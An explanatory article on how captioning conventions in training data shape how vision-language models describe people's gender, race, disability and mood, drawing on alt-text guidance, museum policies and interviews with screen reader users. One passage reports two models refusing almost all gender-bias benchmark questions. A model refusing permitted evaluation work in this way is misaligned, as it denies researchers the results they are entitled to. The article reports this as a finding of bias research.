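# What human captioning conventions teach vision-language models about describing people

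## How does a caption become a model's habit?

A vision-language model is a program that takes images and text as input and relates them to each other or responds in text. Such models describe photographs for blind people, answer questions about screenshots and find pictures that fit a search phrase. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides the usual design into three parts: a visual encoder that turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), a language model that produces the words, and a connecting part that lets the language model use those vectors.

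Vision-language models learn to describe pictures from caption corpora, which are collections of images paired with text. Paid online workers write crowdsourced captions for a dataset, following instructions. Developers gather scraped captions automatically from web pages. These are usually alt text, which web authors write and screen readers speak aloud to blind and low-vision readers. Developers also use synthetic captions, which another model wrote.

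Different kinds of writers follow different conventions about mentioning a stranger's gender, race, mood or purpose. A user who types "describe this image" doesn't say which conventions to follow, so the model falls back on a descriptive default, which is what it says about a person when nobody has asked for a particular kind of description. Captions are the obvious place to look for the source of that default, although later training can change it.

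### One photograph, four captions

Suppose a photograph shows a person with short grey hair who sits in a wheelchair and speaks into a microphone. A crowd stands behind the speaker with placards that read "Access now". The four texts about this photograph in the table are also invented.

| Style | Invented text | Observable | Identity label | Inferred, or known from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
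| Alt text | Person with short grey hair in a wheelchair speaking into a microphone, in front of a crowd with "Access now" placards | hair, wheelchair, microphone, crowd, placards | none | none |
| Crowdsourced caption | An older man in a wheelchair gives an angry speech at a protest | wheelchair, speech, protest (from the placards) | older, man | angry |
| News caption | Disabled activist Robin Hale, 58, speaks at a rally against transport cuts in Leeds, England, Saturday, March 14, 2026 | speaking, rally | disabled | name, activist, exact age, aim of the rally, place, date |
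| Stock-photo caption | Brave disabled woman fighting for equality. Keywords: wheelchair, courage, empowerment, hope | wheelchair | disabled, woman | brave, fighting for equality, courage, empowerment, hope |

An observable description is one a reader can check against the picture. An identity label places the person in a social category such as gender, race or disability. The crowdworker here wrote "man" and the stock contributor wrote "woman", and the picture does not show which is correct. Both words describe perceived gender, the category a viewer assigns from appearance, which may differ from the person's own gender. "Disabled" is a safer guess, but it could also be wrong, because people with a broken leg use wheelchairs too.

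The last column mixes ungrounded inferences with reported facts. "Angry" is an ungrounded inference, a claim that neither the image nor any accompanying text justifies. *Pragmatic descriptions of perceptual stimuli* (van Miltenburg, 2017) gives a real example from Flickr30K, a corpus of crowdsourced captions. Three police officers stand around someone in a grey sweatshirt, and two crowdworkers wrote that the officers were making an arrest. They may have been helping a person who had fallen. The name "Robin Hale" is a fact that the reporter learned by asking. News captions are meant to include such facts. The Associated Press formula, reproduced in Revolutions in Communication's *Write a caption*, requires who and what, then the place and the date, and Mirror News' *Caption Criteria* adds a second part on why the scene matters. A model that learns to write this way has no reporter to supply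 the facts about a new picture. It can copy the form of the caption but will have to make up the facts, unless the corpus builders removed names from the training captions, as in Conceptual Captions.

Stock captions serve buyers who search by theme. Adobe's *Tips for effective titles and keywords* tells contributors to think like a buyer and suggests conceptual keywords such as "solitude" and "milestone". Shutterstock gives a sample list that includes "transgender" alongside "confidence" and "pride". Both companies also warn against guessing at identity. Adobe (2021) wanted contributors to base identity keywords on the model release (the form in which the person pictured gives consent) or on that person's own preference. So an identity label in a stock caption may be better supported than the same label from a crowdworker who saw only the picture, but the training data usually don't record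 this difference.

### Learning by matching

Training on captions takes two main forms. In contrastive training, the model learns which text belongs to which image. It receives a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ captions, turns image $i$ into a vector $x_i$ and caption $i$ into a vector $y_i$, and scores every possible pairing by how closely the two vectors align. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CoCa*, compute the score of image $i$ with caption $k$ as $s_{ik} = x_i \cdot y_k / \sigma$. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is then

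$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Con}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left(\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ki}}}\right)$$

The first logarithm is for matching each image to the right caption, and the second is for matching each caption to the right image. The temperature $\sigma$ sets how strongly differences in alignment affect the loss. The loss falls as each image's vector moves towards its own caption's vector and away from the vectors of the other $N-1$ captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs.

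If only one picture in the batch contains a wheelchair, the word "wheelchair" is nearly enough to match the picture to its caption, while "man" helps little when half the captions contain it. Matching therefore favours details that distinguish a picture from the others, but only if somebody wrote them down. A matching model cannot write a sentence by itself, but developers often reuse its visual encoder in a model that can. LLaVA, an open model that Vo describes, feeds the output of CLIP's encoder into a language model.

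### Learning by predicting the next word

The other form of training makes the model reproduce the caption itself, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For an image $x$ and a caption with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, Yu and colleagues give the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cap}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters $\theta$, assigns to the writer's next token given the image and the writer's earlier tokens. A low loss means that the model found the human caption unsurprising. Truth does not enter the formula. If the crowdworker wrote "angry", the model does better by predicting "angry".

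*Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways to train a visual encoder on web data, captioning images and matching them with captions. With the same data and computing power, captioning was competitive on classification and better on tasks that combine vision and language, though researchers had long considered it the weaker method. Many developers now use both. Yu and colleagues add the two losses together, and *SigLIP 2* (2025) combines a captioning loss with a different matching loss at equal weight. A caption writer's choice of words can thus affect both how a model encodes a person and what it writes about them.

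Some invented numbers show how a tendency among writers hardens into a rule. Take a large group of training images that look alike to the model, all of people speaking into microphones. Their captions call the speaker "man" 60% of the time, "person" 25% and "woman" 15%. The average loss on that one word is

$$-(0.60\log p_{\text{man}} + 0.25\log p_{\text{person}} + 0.15\log p_{\text{woman}})$$

The loss reaches its minimum, about 0.94 with natural logarithms, when the model's probabilities equal the writers' shares. A model that put 98% on "man" and 1% on each alternative would have a loss of about 1.85, roughly twice the minimum. So up to this point, training pushes the model to match how often the writers used each word.

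The exaggeration happens when the model chooses a word. Under greedy search, which the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes as still widely used, the model takes the most probable word at every step. In the invented example that word is "man", so the model writes it every time. Sampling, which draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities, would give "man" about 60 times in 100, "person" 25 and "woman" 15. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about a word that is right 45% of the time, which is over-represented if the model always writes it. Under greedy search, the descriptions in the invented example never mention women, and they no longer reflect the reticence of the quarter of writers who preferred "person".

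The calculation depends on the images looking alike to the model. A beard or a name badge would shift a capable model's probabilities. The 60% also combines how many of the speakers were men with how many writers wrote "man" without good grounds, and the loss cannot separate the two.

Measured cases are milder than the invented one. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied an early system that labelled who was doing what in a photograph by choosing the highest-scoring combination of labels. Women were the cooks in 66% of the cooking images in its training set and in 84% of its predictions. Averaged over all the activities, the lean towards one gender grew by 5 percentage points, though it grew for fewer than half of them. In the most extreme case, men made up 88% of the people tuning something in the training images and all of them in the predictions. *Exposing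 and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) found a related habit in a model trained on COCO, another crowdsourced corpus. The model used gendered words for people on a bicycle or a horse when nobody could have told their gender from the picture. The study traced this to training captions that often did the same.

### What goes without saying

Captions also leave things out, and the omissions follow a pattern. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) looked at photographs in which annotators had labelled everything visible. Captions mentioned an average of 2.7 of the roughly eight main objects in each picture.

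Reporting bias is the name for this gap between what a picture contains and what people say about it. The stock example comes from Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*: people call a yellow scooter yellow but seldom bother to say so of bananas. A model trained directly on their captions learns to imitate the omission. Misra and colleagues split the prediction in two,

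$$h(y \mid I) = \sum_{j \in \{0,1\}} r(y \mid z=j, I)\, v(z=j \mid I)$$

Here $v$ is the probability that a feature is present ($z=1$) or absent ($z=0$) in image $I$, $r$ is the probability that a writer mentions it or not ($y$) in each case, and $h$ is the resulting probability that the caption mentions it or not. If a banana is yellow with probability 0.99 and writers mention the colour of yellow bananas one time in twenty, the probability of a mention is about 0.05. Ordinary caption training fits only $h$, and a low probability of a mention could mean either that the feature is missing or that it is too obvious to mention.

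*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) explains what captions leave out through the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, one of which is that speakers should give as much information as the occasion needs and no more. To test whether writers omit things by choice, the researchers had different groups caption the same 100 COCO photographs under different instructions. With COCO's own instructions, which rule out talk of past or future events, 2 in 100 captions mentioned something absent from the scene and 2 placed the scene in time. When the instructions asked for such content, the figures rose to 52 and 44. Collecting more captions of the usual kind does little to fill the gaps, because the new writers leave out the same things. But when the researchers raised the share of counting examples in one model's additional training data to 39%, its counting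 score reached 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after the same amount of ordinary data.

As with counting, writers describing people mention what departs from their expectations and leave out what they expect. van Miltenburg cites the caption "Man not wearing a shirt playing tennis", which implies that tennis players normally wear shirts. In the same corpus, crowdworkers named the race of Black and Asian babies far more often than that of white babies. Expectations also depend on who is writing. For one photograph of a woman taking a picture, English captions had "Asian woman" and Chinese captions had "middle-aged woman".

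CLIP shows something like this default. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) tested whether CLIP placed a face closer to "a photo of a person" or to the same phrase with a race added. White faces were closer to the plain phrase in 51%, 54% and 33% of images in three collections, and in two of the collections this was clearly less common for the other groups. This is more a difference between groups than a firm rule, since most white faces in one collection were closer to the phrase with a race added. Earlier work by Wolfe and Caliskan, which *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) summarises, found that CLIP preferred the bare label "person" for white and male faces.

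Almost any writer would mention the wheelchair in the protest photograph, but hardly anyone would caption a picture "a non-disabled man gives a speech". A model that copies these writers will mention disability when it is visible and treat its absence as normal.

### What post-training can change

Few people use a model straight after caption training. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) lists the usual stages: training the visual encoder, connecting it to a language model, tuning the combined model on instructions with example answers, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens answers that score well. The last two belong to post-training, the training on instructions, examples and preferences that shapes how a model behaves. According to *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026), models that have not yet gone through instruction tuning mostly produce short descriptive phrases. Instruction tuning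 minimises the same word-by-word loss as captioning, with the user's instruction added to the input. The model still learns by imitation, but now it imitates the people or models that wrote the example answers. According to Vo, it learns, among other things, how long an answer should be, when to admit ignorance and how to respond to sensitive content in an image.

Researchers disagree about how deeply post-training changes a model. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it which format to answer in. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports critics' objection that many tasks need a great deal of post-training before performance levels off. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six language models' internal representations with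 their answers, before and after post-training. The training mainly changed how the models turned representations into answers, and changed the representations less. It made some judgments worse and corrected others, and in one experiment 2,000 labelled examples were enough to set the direction of the change. The models were text-only and judged authorship and truth, so the results are only a plausible guide to how post-training affects descriptions of people.

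In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), Hirota, Boone and colleagues put questions from a gender-bias benchmark to two 2025 models. GPT-5 refused 97% of them and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 98%. The researchers then attached a face as the user's own photograph and asked for a story about an imaginary person. No model refused, and across the 20 models tested, stories for male users more often featured mechanics and stories for female users more often featured nurses. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) found that even without retraining, gendered example captions in the prompt can shift a model's own captions towards the gender shown.

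A model can learn a neutral default and still keep an old habit. In the invented example, suppose post-training raises "person" from 25% to 90% and shrinks the other two words in proportion, "man" from 60% to 8% and "woman" from 15% to 2%. A model that always picks the likeliest word now answers "person" every time it gets an open-ended prompt, which asks for a free description. Given a forced-choice prompt that allows only "man" or "woman", it answers "man" every time, because "man" is still four times as likely as "woman". *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found a similar pattern in real models, which gave neutral free descriptions but mostly male guesses when forced to choose.

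## What does alt-text guidance say about describing people?

The main international standard for alt text is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). As Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) summarize the standard in *It's Complicated*, a good description gives the most important information a viewer would get from the image and leaves out what the surrounding text already provides.

By that test, the right words depend on the page as well as the picture. For the invented protest photograph of a grey-haired speaker in a wheelchair, "Person speaking into a microphone at a rally" would be enough on a page about hiring microphones. On a page about step-free transport, the alt text would need to mention the wheelchair. Sometimes it is best to leave out alt text altogether. The Open Notebook's *Guide to Using Alt-text to Make Images More Accessible*, written for journalists, omits it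 for a plain headshot whose caption names the person. Britain's Government Digital Service goes further, according to *Alternative text in action* (2024). It advises writers to leave the alt text empty and describe the image in the body of the page, where people with low vision can use the description too.

Scraping removes this context. When a model trains on the protest photograph paired with "Person speaking into a microphone at a rally", nothing in that pair shows why the writer left out the wheelchair. The writer may have thought it irrelevant or mentioned it in the next paragraph.

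WCAG doesn't settle how to describe people. Bennett and colleagues found that best-practice guides lacked advice on when and how to describe someone's appearance respectfully. Other organisations have written their own rules. Some tell writers to mention race or gender only when it is relevant, some want race stated routinely, and some prefer describing visible features to naming categories.

### Only when relevant

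The BBC takes the first approach. Johny Cassidy, a blind journalist who led the BBC's work on alt-text guidance, writes in a Press Gazette column that alt text should mention race or ethnicity only when relevant, as the BBC News style guide also requires (Cassidy, 2024, *How alt text can stop visual data journalism being 'unequal' experience*). The University of Bath applies the same rule to gender and other characteristics in *Making images on a web page accessible*. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Identity and Inclusion in Alt Text* advises writers to consider whether a detail is "essential to understanding the image in its context".

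The rule follows from WCAG's test, and it keeps alt text short. Cassidy suggests about 150 characters and The Open Notebook fewer than 125. Writers also have to guess less often about details such as a stranger's race.

The weakness of using relevance as the test is that somebody has to decide what is relevant, and that person is usually sighted. Publishers and readers can also want different things from the same picture. The BBC's *Accessibility checklist* recommends alt text that describes "the editorial intent of an image", which is the publisher's reason for using it. One of the people Bennett and colleagues interviewed, whom they call Sasqya, has wavy, frizzy hair and wants to know whether the model advertising a hair product looks like her, but the shop may have picked the photograph for its cheerful mood.

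Writers' expectations also shape what they consider relevant. The crowdworkers who were more likely to name a baby's race when the baby wasn't white may well have felt they were mentioning only what was notable. The Open Notebook guards against this by calling for consistency. It treats whether to describe physical appearance as unsettled and leaves the decision to each newsroom, but says any newsroom that describes race, age or hair should do so "for all people, not just some".

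### What readers hear in "a person"

Haben Girma, a deafblind human rights lawyer, objects to leaving race out of image descriptions. In a post quoted in *The case for describing race in alternative text attributes* (Adegbite, 2022), she wrote that blind people often tell her they had thought she was white. Her advice was "When you do image descriptions, don't skip race." Adegbite, a product designer, argues that when a description leaves race out, readers assume what society treats as the default, which is usually white.

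Adegbite gives three before-and-after examples, all from the history of American segregation. In one, "Woman walking ahead of crowd, with woman screaming behind her" becomes a description of Elizabeth Eckford, a Black student, walking ahead of a white crowd. The revised descriptions are clearly better, but they don't help much in choosing between the rules, because a BBC journalist would also mention race in all three. The rules differ mainly on ordinary pictures, such as a stock photograph of someone at a laptop, where race has nothing to do with the page.

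For those pictures, the accessibility specialist Léonie Watson, quoted by the University of Colorado Boulder, makes a slightly different argument. She thinks a reader who hears "a person" will probably imagine someone like themselves, because "you are your own normal". A Black reader would then picture a Black person, whereas on Adegbite's account the same reader would often picture a white one. Both Girma and Watson think readers imagine details that the word "person" leaves out, but Girma offers an anecdote and Watson a thought experiment, so neither shows how often readers do this in either way.

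To state race consistently, a writer has to know it. Adegbite's subjects are mostly historical figures whose race is on record. DigitalNC, a digital archive in North Carolina, tells its staff to state race, including "white", when they know it "with high certainty based on context". DubBot's *More descriptive alt text* has the tip "Describe the race (and gender, if possible)" followed by "Don't assume race or gender." A writer can follow both tips when the subject is known, but describing a stranger in a stock photograph by race or gender would require an assumption, so the writer has to use "person".

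### What the museums wrote

Museums have tried to get round this by describing what is visible. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) compares the policies of two museums, the Museum of Contemporary Art Chicago (MCA) and Cooper Hewitt, the Smithsonian's design museum in New York. The accessibility consultant Sina Bahram advised both and co-wrote Cooper Hewitt's *Guidelines for Image Description*. The two policies are clearly similar, but some small differences in wording matter.

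| | Cooper Hewitt | MCA |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | "Person" when unknown; describe gender where "clearly performed and/or verifiable" | "Person" by default, except where gender is "clearly evident and verifiable" |
| Skin tone and race | Five skin tones, from light to dark; "black" or "white" where skin tone is obvious; ethnicity where known and verified | "Light-skinned" or "dark-skinned" when clearly visible; terms such as "Latino" where obvious and known |
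| Age | Terms from "baby" to "older person" | Nearly the same list |
| Disability | Describe visible physical disabilities | No rule |
| Recognisable people | Name them and describe their appearance too | Writers may name them |

As Hanley and colleagues point out, the "or" in Cooper Hewitt's rule on gender seems to let its writers state a gender that nobody has verified, provided the person clearly performs it. The museum illustrates the rule with two images. The first is a 1967 drawing of a convertible, with a blond man at the wheel and a woman in a red bikini leaning on the windshield. The museum uses "man" and "woman" here because it considers gender clearly performed and important to the content. The second shows two visitors in an interactive installation, one in a halter top and one with long hair, and the museum calls them "people" because it doesn't know how they identify. The distinction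 makes sense, since a wrong label can't hurt a figure in a drawing. Elsewhere the museum is less strict, and calls a saxophonist in a pinstripe suit "a man" without explaining how the writer knew.

When alt text describes features instead of stating a gender, readers are left to guess the gender themselves. Many people who hear about a halter top and long hair will think of women, and Cooper Hewitt concedes that features tend to suggest masculinity or femininity. So a feature description may not be neutral, but it does give readers the evidence for the guess.

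Bahram defends the approach to race similarly, arguing that museums can describe skin colour but not ethnicity "because one can be seen, and the other one is inferred". The guidelines don't fully follow this distinction, because they allow "black" and "white" wherever skin tone is obvious, and most readers will take those as words for race. Neither museum asks writers to verify age, though calling a stranger an "older person" is also a guess from appearance.

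For disability, the museums' approach works better. Cooper Hewitt says writers should describe physical disabilities. Its examples mention a wheelchair but, as Hanley and colleagues note, never use the word "disabled". Bahram says that when a picture shows someone using a wheelchair, he isn't necessarily interested in identifying a disability, but that in some contexts it would be critical to know about the chair. He worries that writers who find the subject difficult will leave it out, which he calls "implicit censorship".

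Most of this careful wording is left out of the alt text. Cooper Hewitt writes two descriptions for many images, an alt text of about fifteen words and a long description of up to several paragraphs. The long description of the saxophonist begins "A medium-dark skinned man", while the alt text is "A man plays a tenor saxophone". The long description of a playground mentions two children in wheelchairs and the skin tone of several others, but the alt text has only a "group of children playing on an accessible playground structure". For a portrait of Michelle Obama, the guidelines offer one alt text with skin tone and one without. A scraper that collects alt text would mostly pick up the short versions, which in the saxophonist's case include his unverified gender but omit his visible skin tone.

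### Actions and intentions

There is much less guidance on what people in pictures are doing and why. DubBot, an accessibility software company, explicitly tells writers to describe appearances and actions "rather than intentions that can be based on your own interpretations". Under this rule, a description of the police photograph in van Miltenburg's corpus would say that three officers are standing around someone and leave out the word "arrest".

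Cooper Hewitt generally limits writers to what they can see but allows interpretation where it helps the reader picture the content. For example, its description of the Accessible Icon, a redesigned wheelchair symbol, explains that the figure's arm extends back "to show they are moving themselves forward without assistance". This states a purpose, but the designers drew the icon to convey it, and a list of angles and lines would confuse the reader. Other Cooper Hewitt examples are harder to justify, such as "a flirtatious smile" for the woman in the bikini and "a calm and commanding gaze" for Michelle Obama. Carnegie Museum of Art's *Image Descriptions* invites writers to describe an image's mood if it is apparent. In its sample wording, two figures "appear to whisper to each other", which at least signals that the whispering is an inference.

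Several volunteers sent the MCA very different descriptions of the same image. O'Carroll and Majumdar write in *Reading Images* that this showed them how subjective looking is, and the museum then brought the volunteers together to describe images as a group. One result was a pair of texts for a painting by Laylah Ali of masked, green-headed figures. The long text describes the figures hanging from the top of the frame, reaching for belts, and carrying smaller figures with belts around their necks. The short text says they "engage in sinister acts with belts".

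An interpretation often takes fewer words than the observations behind it. The word "sinister" can replace a paragraph of description, and "making an arrest" is shorter than an account of where everyone is standing. Guidance to be brief therefore conflicts with guidance to describe only what is observed, and the pressure to be brief is strong in alt text.

Alt text can also take its interpretation of an image from nearby text. The Open Notebook tells writers to "describe only what is in the image", yet one of its examples reads "A healthcare worker wearing white surgical gloves pricks a patient’s finger." The gloves don't prove that the person is a healthcare worker, but the caption explains that a malaria surveillance officer is testing a family at home. A reader of the page has that evidence. A model trained on only the picture and the alt text does not, so the example trains it to call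 people wearing gloves healthcare workers.

### What 25 screen reader users wanted

Most of this guidance comes from people who describe images for others. Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 screen reader users who read image descriptions and are often described wrongly themselves. Seventeen were Black, Indigenous or people of color, eleven were transgender or non-binary, and three belonged to both groups. The researchers recruited through activist groups, so the interviewees were probably more comfortable talking about identity than blind people in general. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes and covered how participants describe themselves, what they want to know about others, and what they think of AI-generated descriptions.

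The participants wanted to know much more about other people's appearance than they usually heard. Nineteen said this mattered when the conversation was about identity. A Black deafblind man whom the researchers call Blue got into an online argument with an activist whose gender he didn't know. The activist told him he was talking like a typical man to someone presenting as a woman. About half of the participants wanted to know who appears in the media, and about half wanted to "read a room", meaning to work out who is present and how openly they can speak. Sophie, who is Indian, heard a colleague complain of earning less than a man and only then learned that the colleague was Black. She said they might have talked about such things earlier if she had known.

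Participants said far less about themselves. Of the 22 who posted photographs at least monthly, 21 wrote descriptions. Twenty regularly mentioned their clothing and what they were doing, and 17 mentioned things like white canes and guide dogs. Only three regularly gave their race, gender and disabilities, and not with every picture. One of them, Aqua, includes these details occasionally as a reminder, but otherwise wants readers to notice things like a new bracelet. The main reason participants gave for leaving out their appearance was that their friends already know what they look like. Of the 19 who didn't regularly give these details, 11 thought they would describe their appearance in a public post, and 16 would do so if they were speaking about race, gender or disability.

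This is weaker support for the relevance rule than it appears, because the person in the picture decides what is relevant and knows who is reading. The researchers use a photograph of someone walking down a street with a cane to show how much the wording can vary. The text can begin "A Black, disabled, non-binary person" if the describer knows the terms the person uses for themselves, or "a person with darker skin" if not. For friends, "Leila" may be enough.

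All the participants wanted to be described in the words they use for themselves, and wanted describers to ask or check a profile where possible. In *Race and ethnicity*, the University of Edinburgh similarly tells its staff to ask people how they would like to be described whenever race is relevant. When the describer can't find out, 24 of the 25 participants thought concrete visual details were more appropriate than identity labels. This is similar to the museums' solution, and was the closest the group came to agreeing on wording.

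Some participants still thought that describing skin as "light" or "dark" could feed colorism, prejudice based on shade of skin. Hoang asked what "medium skin tone" is supposed to mean to someone who has never perceived colour. A few transgender and non-binary participants wanted describers to state their gender, and to get it right, because it affirmed who they were. Two participants thought careful wording withheld information from blind readers. They argued that a sighted describer who has made an assumption about someone's identity should share it.

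Some of them also didn't want appearance in every description. Sophie worried that constant mention would draw more attention to race than a sighted person's glance does. Marvelette feared it would embolden prejudice among blind people, though she didn't think anyone should keep the information from them on principle. Yvonne thought the expectation could pressure minorities to disclose more than they wished. These objections count against Girma's rule even when the describer knows the facts.

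Edwards (2023), in *The Who and How of Image Accessibility in Practice*, asks how a wrong guess harms the person shown, the screen reader user and the platform that hosts the image. Bennett and colleagues have some evidence about harm to the person shown. Nineteen participants knew that others had misrepresented them, in person or in descriptions, and 13 said it had significantly hurt them. Those 13 included nine of the eleven transgender and non-binary participants but only four of the seventeen people of color. The numbers are small and don't show that mistakes about race are harmless, but they do suggest that a describer should need better grounds for a gender label than guidance often requires. Aqua, who had put a lot of time and effort into teaching people to write image descriptions, called it "pretty painful" when someone used one to misgender them.

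### When an AI writes the description

In 2021 the participants were mostly imagining future tools, because few automatic descriptions covered identity. Microsoft's Seeing AI app was an exception that guessed age and gender. It once told Creo, who is neither a man nor a woman, that they were a happy 35-year-old woman, and another time that they were a happy 50-year-old man. Six participants thought companies should release AI that describes race, gender and disability despite the errors, nine wanted companies to deal with the likely harms first, and ten doubted that AI should describe these things at all. Parker preferred "something rather than nothing", but Tracey dreaded having to correct the software after every upload. Some of the sceptics pointed out that a blind reader who has only the AI's description may have no way to tell that it is wrong.

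For *Beyond Visual Perception*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 visually impaired people who used Be My AI, an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4, in their daily lives, and studied 50 of its descriptions. The app mentioned gender, age and sometimes ethnicity. One participant enjoyed hearing that a friend in a picture was East Asian, because "as a blind person, you don't know that all the time". But eight of the nine participants who discussed descriptions of identity had found some inaccurate or insensitive. The app mistook a hidden ponytail for short hair and got the person's gender wrong. It also called someone "an old woman" because of her grey hair. The participant who reported this would have preferred "a woman with grey hair".

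Another participant had a picture of a woman with short hair, and the app called her "a person". Xie and colleagues list this among the app's inaccuracies, but it would have been correct under either museum's rules unless the app could verify her gender. The participant already knew her gender and considered the neutral word a failure. Cautious wording can therefore disappoint a reader who is asking about a friend, even though it protects strangers from being misgendered.

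The users also disagreed about whether the app should interpret photographs. It tended to end its descriptions with a mood or an emotion. One participant, tired of hearing that a cat looked "peaceful and happy and rested", wanted "only" the facts. Another liked the interpretations of her dogs' moods as long as she could change them. Both were talking about animals, so their views may not carry over to people. The photographs and descriptions date from the app's first months, and newer models may make fewer mistakes, but greater accuracy wouldn't determine how much interpretation a reader wants.

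The app did change who decides what is relevant. Alt text is fixed when somebody publishes it, but eleven of the fourteen participants asked the app follow-up questions, and seven of them did so to learn more about people's expressions, clothes or actions. That suits a reader like Sasqya, who can ask about the model's hair. It helps less when readers don't know there is anything to ask about, as with Sophie, who had no reason to ask whether her colleague was Black.

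## What were crowdworkers told to write, and what did they write?

The crowdworkers who captioned COCO had only a photograph, a text box and seven instructions, whereas people who write alt text know which page the picture is for. For *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) hired the crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and collected just over a million captions. Most photographs got five captions, each written independently.

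### COCO's seven instructions

The first instruction was to "describe all the important parts of the scene", and another was to leave out unimportant details. Neither defined what makes a detail important. Alt-text guidance has a similar relevance rule, but alt-text writers can judge relevance from the page where the image appears, which the crowdworkers didn't have.

The third instruction was not to start with "There is". This is a rule about style, but it also means that workers usually open with a noun, which for a picture of a person is often "man" or "woman".

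Three more instructions bar workers from describing what might have happened in the past or future, describing what a person might say, and giving people proper names. For the invented protest photograph, these bans rule out "is about to lead a march", an imagined quotation from the speaker, and the name "Robin Hale". They allow "angry", because anger is neither speech nor a past or future event. They would also allow "making an arrest" for the police photograph in Flickr30K. One of Chen and colleagues' sample captions begins "The man at bat readies to swing", which states a gender and an intention without breaking any rule.

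The last instruction sets a minimum of eight words. "A man speaks into a microphone" has six, so the worker has to add something. The worker could mention the crowd or the placards, but could also reach eight words by describing the man, as in "An angry older man speaks into a microphone."

None of the seven instructions mentions gender, race, age, disability or emotion. They also don't tell workers who will read the caption or what it is for.

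### The other two sets of instructions

Flickr30K has about 30,000 photographs, also with five captions each. *Talking about other people* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2018) reproduces an abridged version of its instructions. Workers had to write one simple sentence of under 100 characters that accurately described the activities, people, animals and objects in the picture. The instructions also included the rule "Do not make unfounded assumptions about what is occurring." This rule is broader than any in COCO's list, although a worker could take it to cover only events, not identities. Flickr30K's workers didn't know who would read their captions either.

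*Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (Gurari, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes VizWiz-Captions, a corpus built from 39,181 photographs that blind people had taken and sent to an app for help. The instructions to workers kept COCO's eight-word minimum and its ban on describing the past or future, and banned speculation about what people might be thinking as well as saying. They also asked workers to describe everything "that may be important to a person who is blind". *I Hope This Is Helpful* (Simons, Gurari and Fleischmann, 2020) reports that the instructions suggested that workers imagine a phone call to a friend.

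The captions were longer than COCO's, averaging 13.0 words against 11.3, and had more adjectives. Gurari and colleagues suggest that knowing the audience may have motivated workers to describe more, but the scenes may also have been more complex.

Workers knew that the reader was blind but were still unsure what that reader wanted. Simons and colleagues analysed 1,064 comments from 577 of the workers. In 104 comments, workers asked for examples of a good description, and in 16 they wanted to know more about the purpose of the images or other context. Captions of the same picture also varied about as much as they do in COCO.

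The published VizWiz-Captions collection leaves out photographs that show people's faces, to protect their privacy. It might otherwise have shown whether workers describe strangers differently for a blind reader. Gurari and colleagues suspect that the people who remain appear mostly as hands, legs and torsos, or in pictures on magazine covers and packaging.

### Guesses in the captions

The builders of Flickr8K, a smaller corpus that became part of Flickr30K, gave workers no information about where a picture came from. They concluded that the captions "focus only on the information that can be obtained from the image alone". In a simple model of how often workers agree on a word, Chen and colleagues similarly assumed that a worker uses a word only if the thing it refers to is in the picture.

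van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, shows that workers often supplied the missing context themselves. One photograph shows a blond woman and a bald man with his arms crossed, looking at each other. Only one of the five workers wrote roughly that. Three wrote about a boss or manager talking to an employee, and two of those three made the woman the employee. The fifth wrote about employees discussing work.

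He sorted such ungrounded inferences, which he calls unwarranted inferences, into six types.

| Type | What the picture shows | What workers wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Two people facing each other | A boss scolding a worker |
| Ethnicity | A dark-skinned person, not necessarily in the United States | "African-American" |
| Event | People sitting in a gym | They are watching a game |
| Goal | A man fastening a climbing harness | He is doing it to have fun |
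| Relation | An older person with children nearby | A parent |
| Status or occupation | A man in a workshop | A graphics designer |

van Miltenburg found these by looking through part of the corpus, so the list gives no indication of how common each type is. Many of the guesses may also be correct, since older people photographed with small children often are their parents. But three workers who agree that they see a boss may simply share a stereotype, and a model trained on their captions will learn it.

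German and Dutch speakers make these guesses too. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) compared English, German and Dutch captions of 1,014 Flickr30K photographs, with five captions per photograph in each language. Workers in all three languages called an older woman in one picture the grandmother. One German worker described two airline stewards in trouser suits as lesbians.

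Some details in captions look like guesses but come from knowledge that most viewers lack. All five Dutch workers recognised a street organ in a shopping street, while an English-speaking worker called it "an unusual looking vehicle". Two Americans identified a man's football jersey as a Denver Broncos jersey, but none of the Dutch or German workers did.

### Whose race gets a mention

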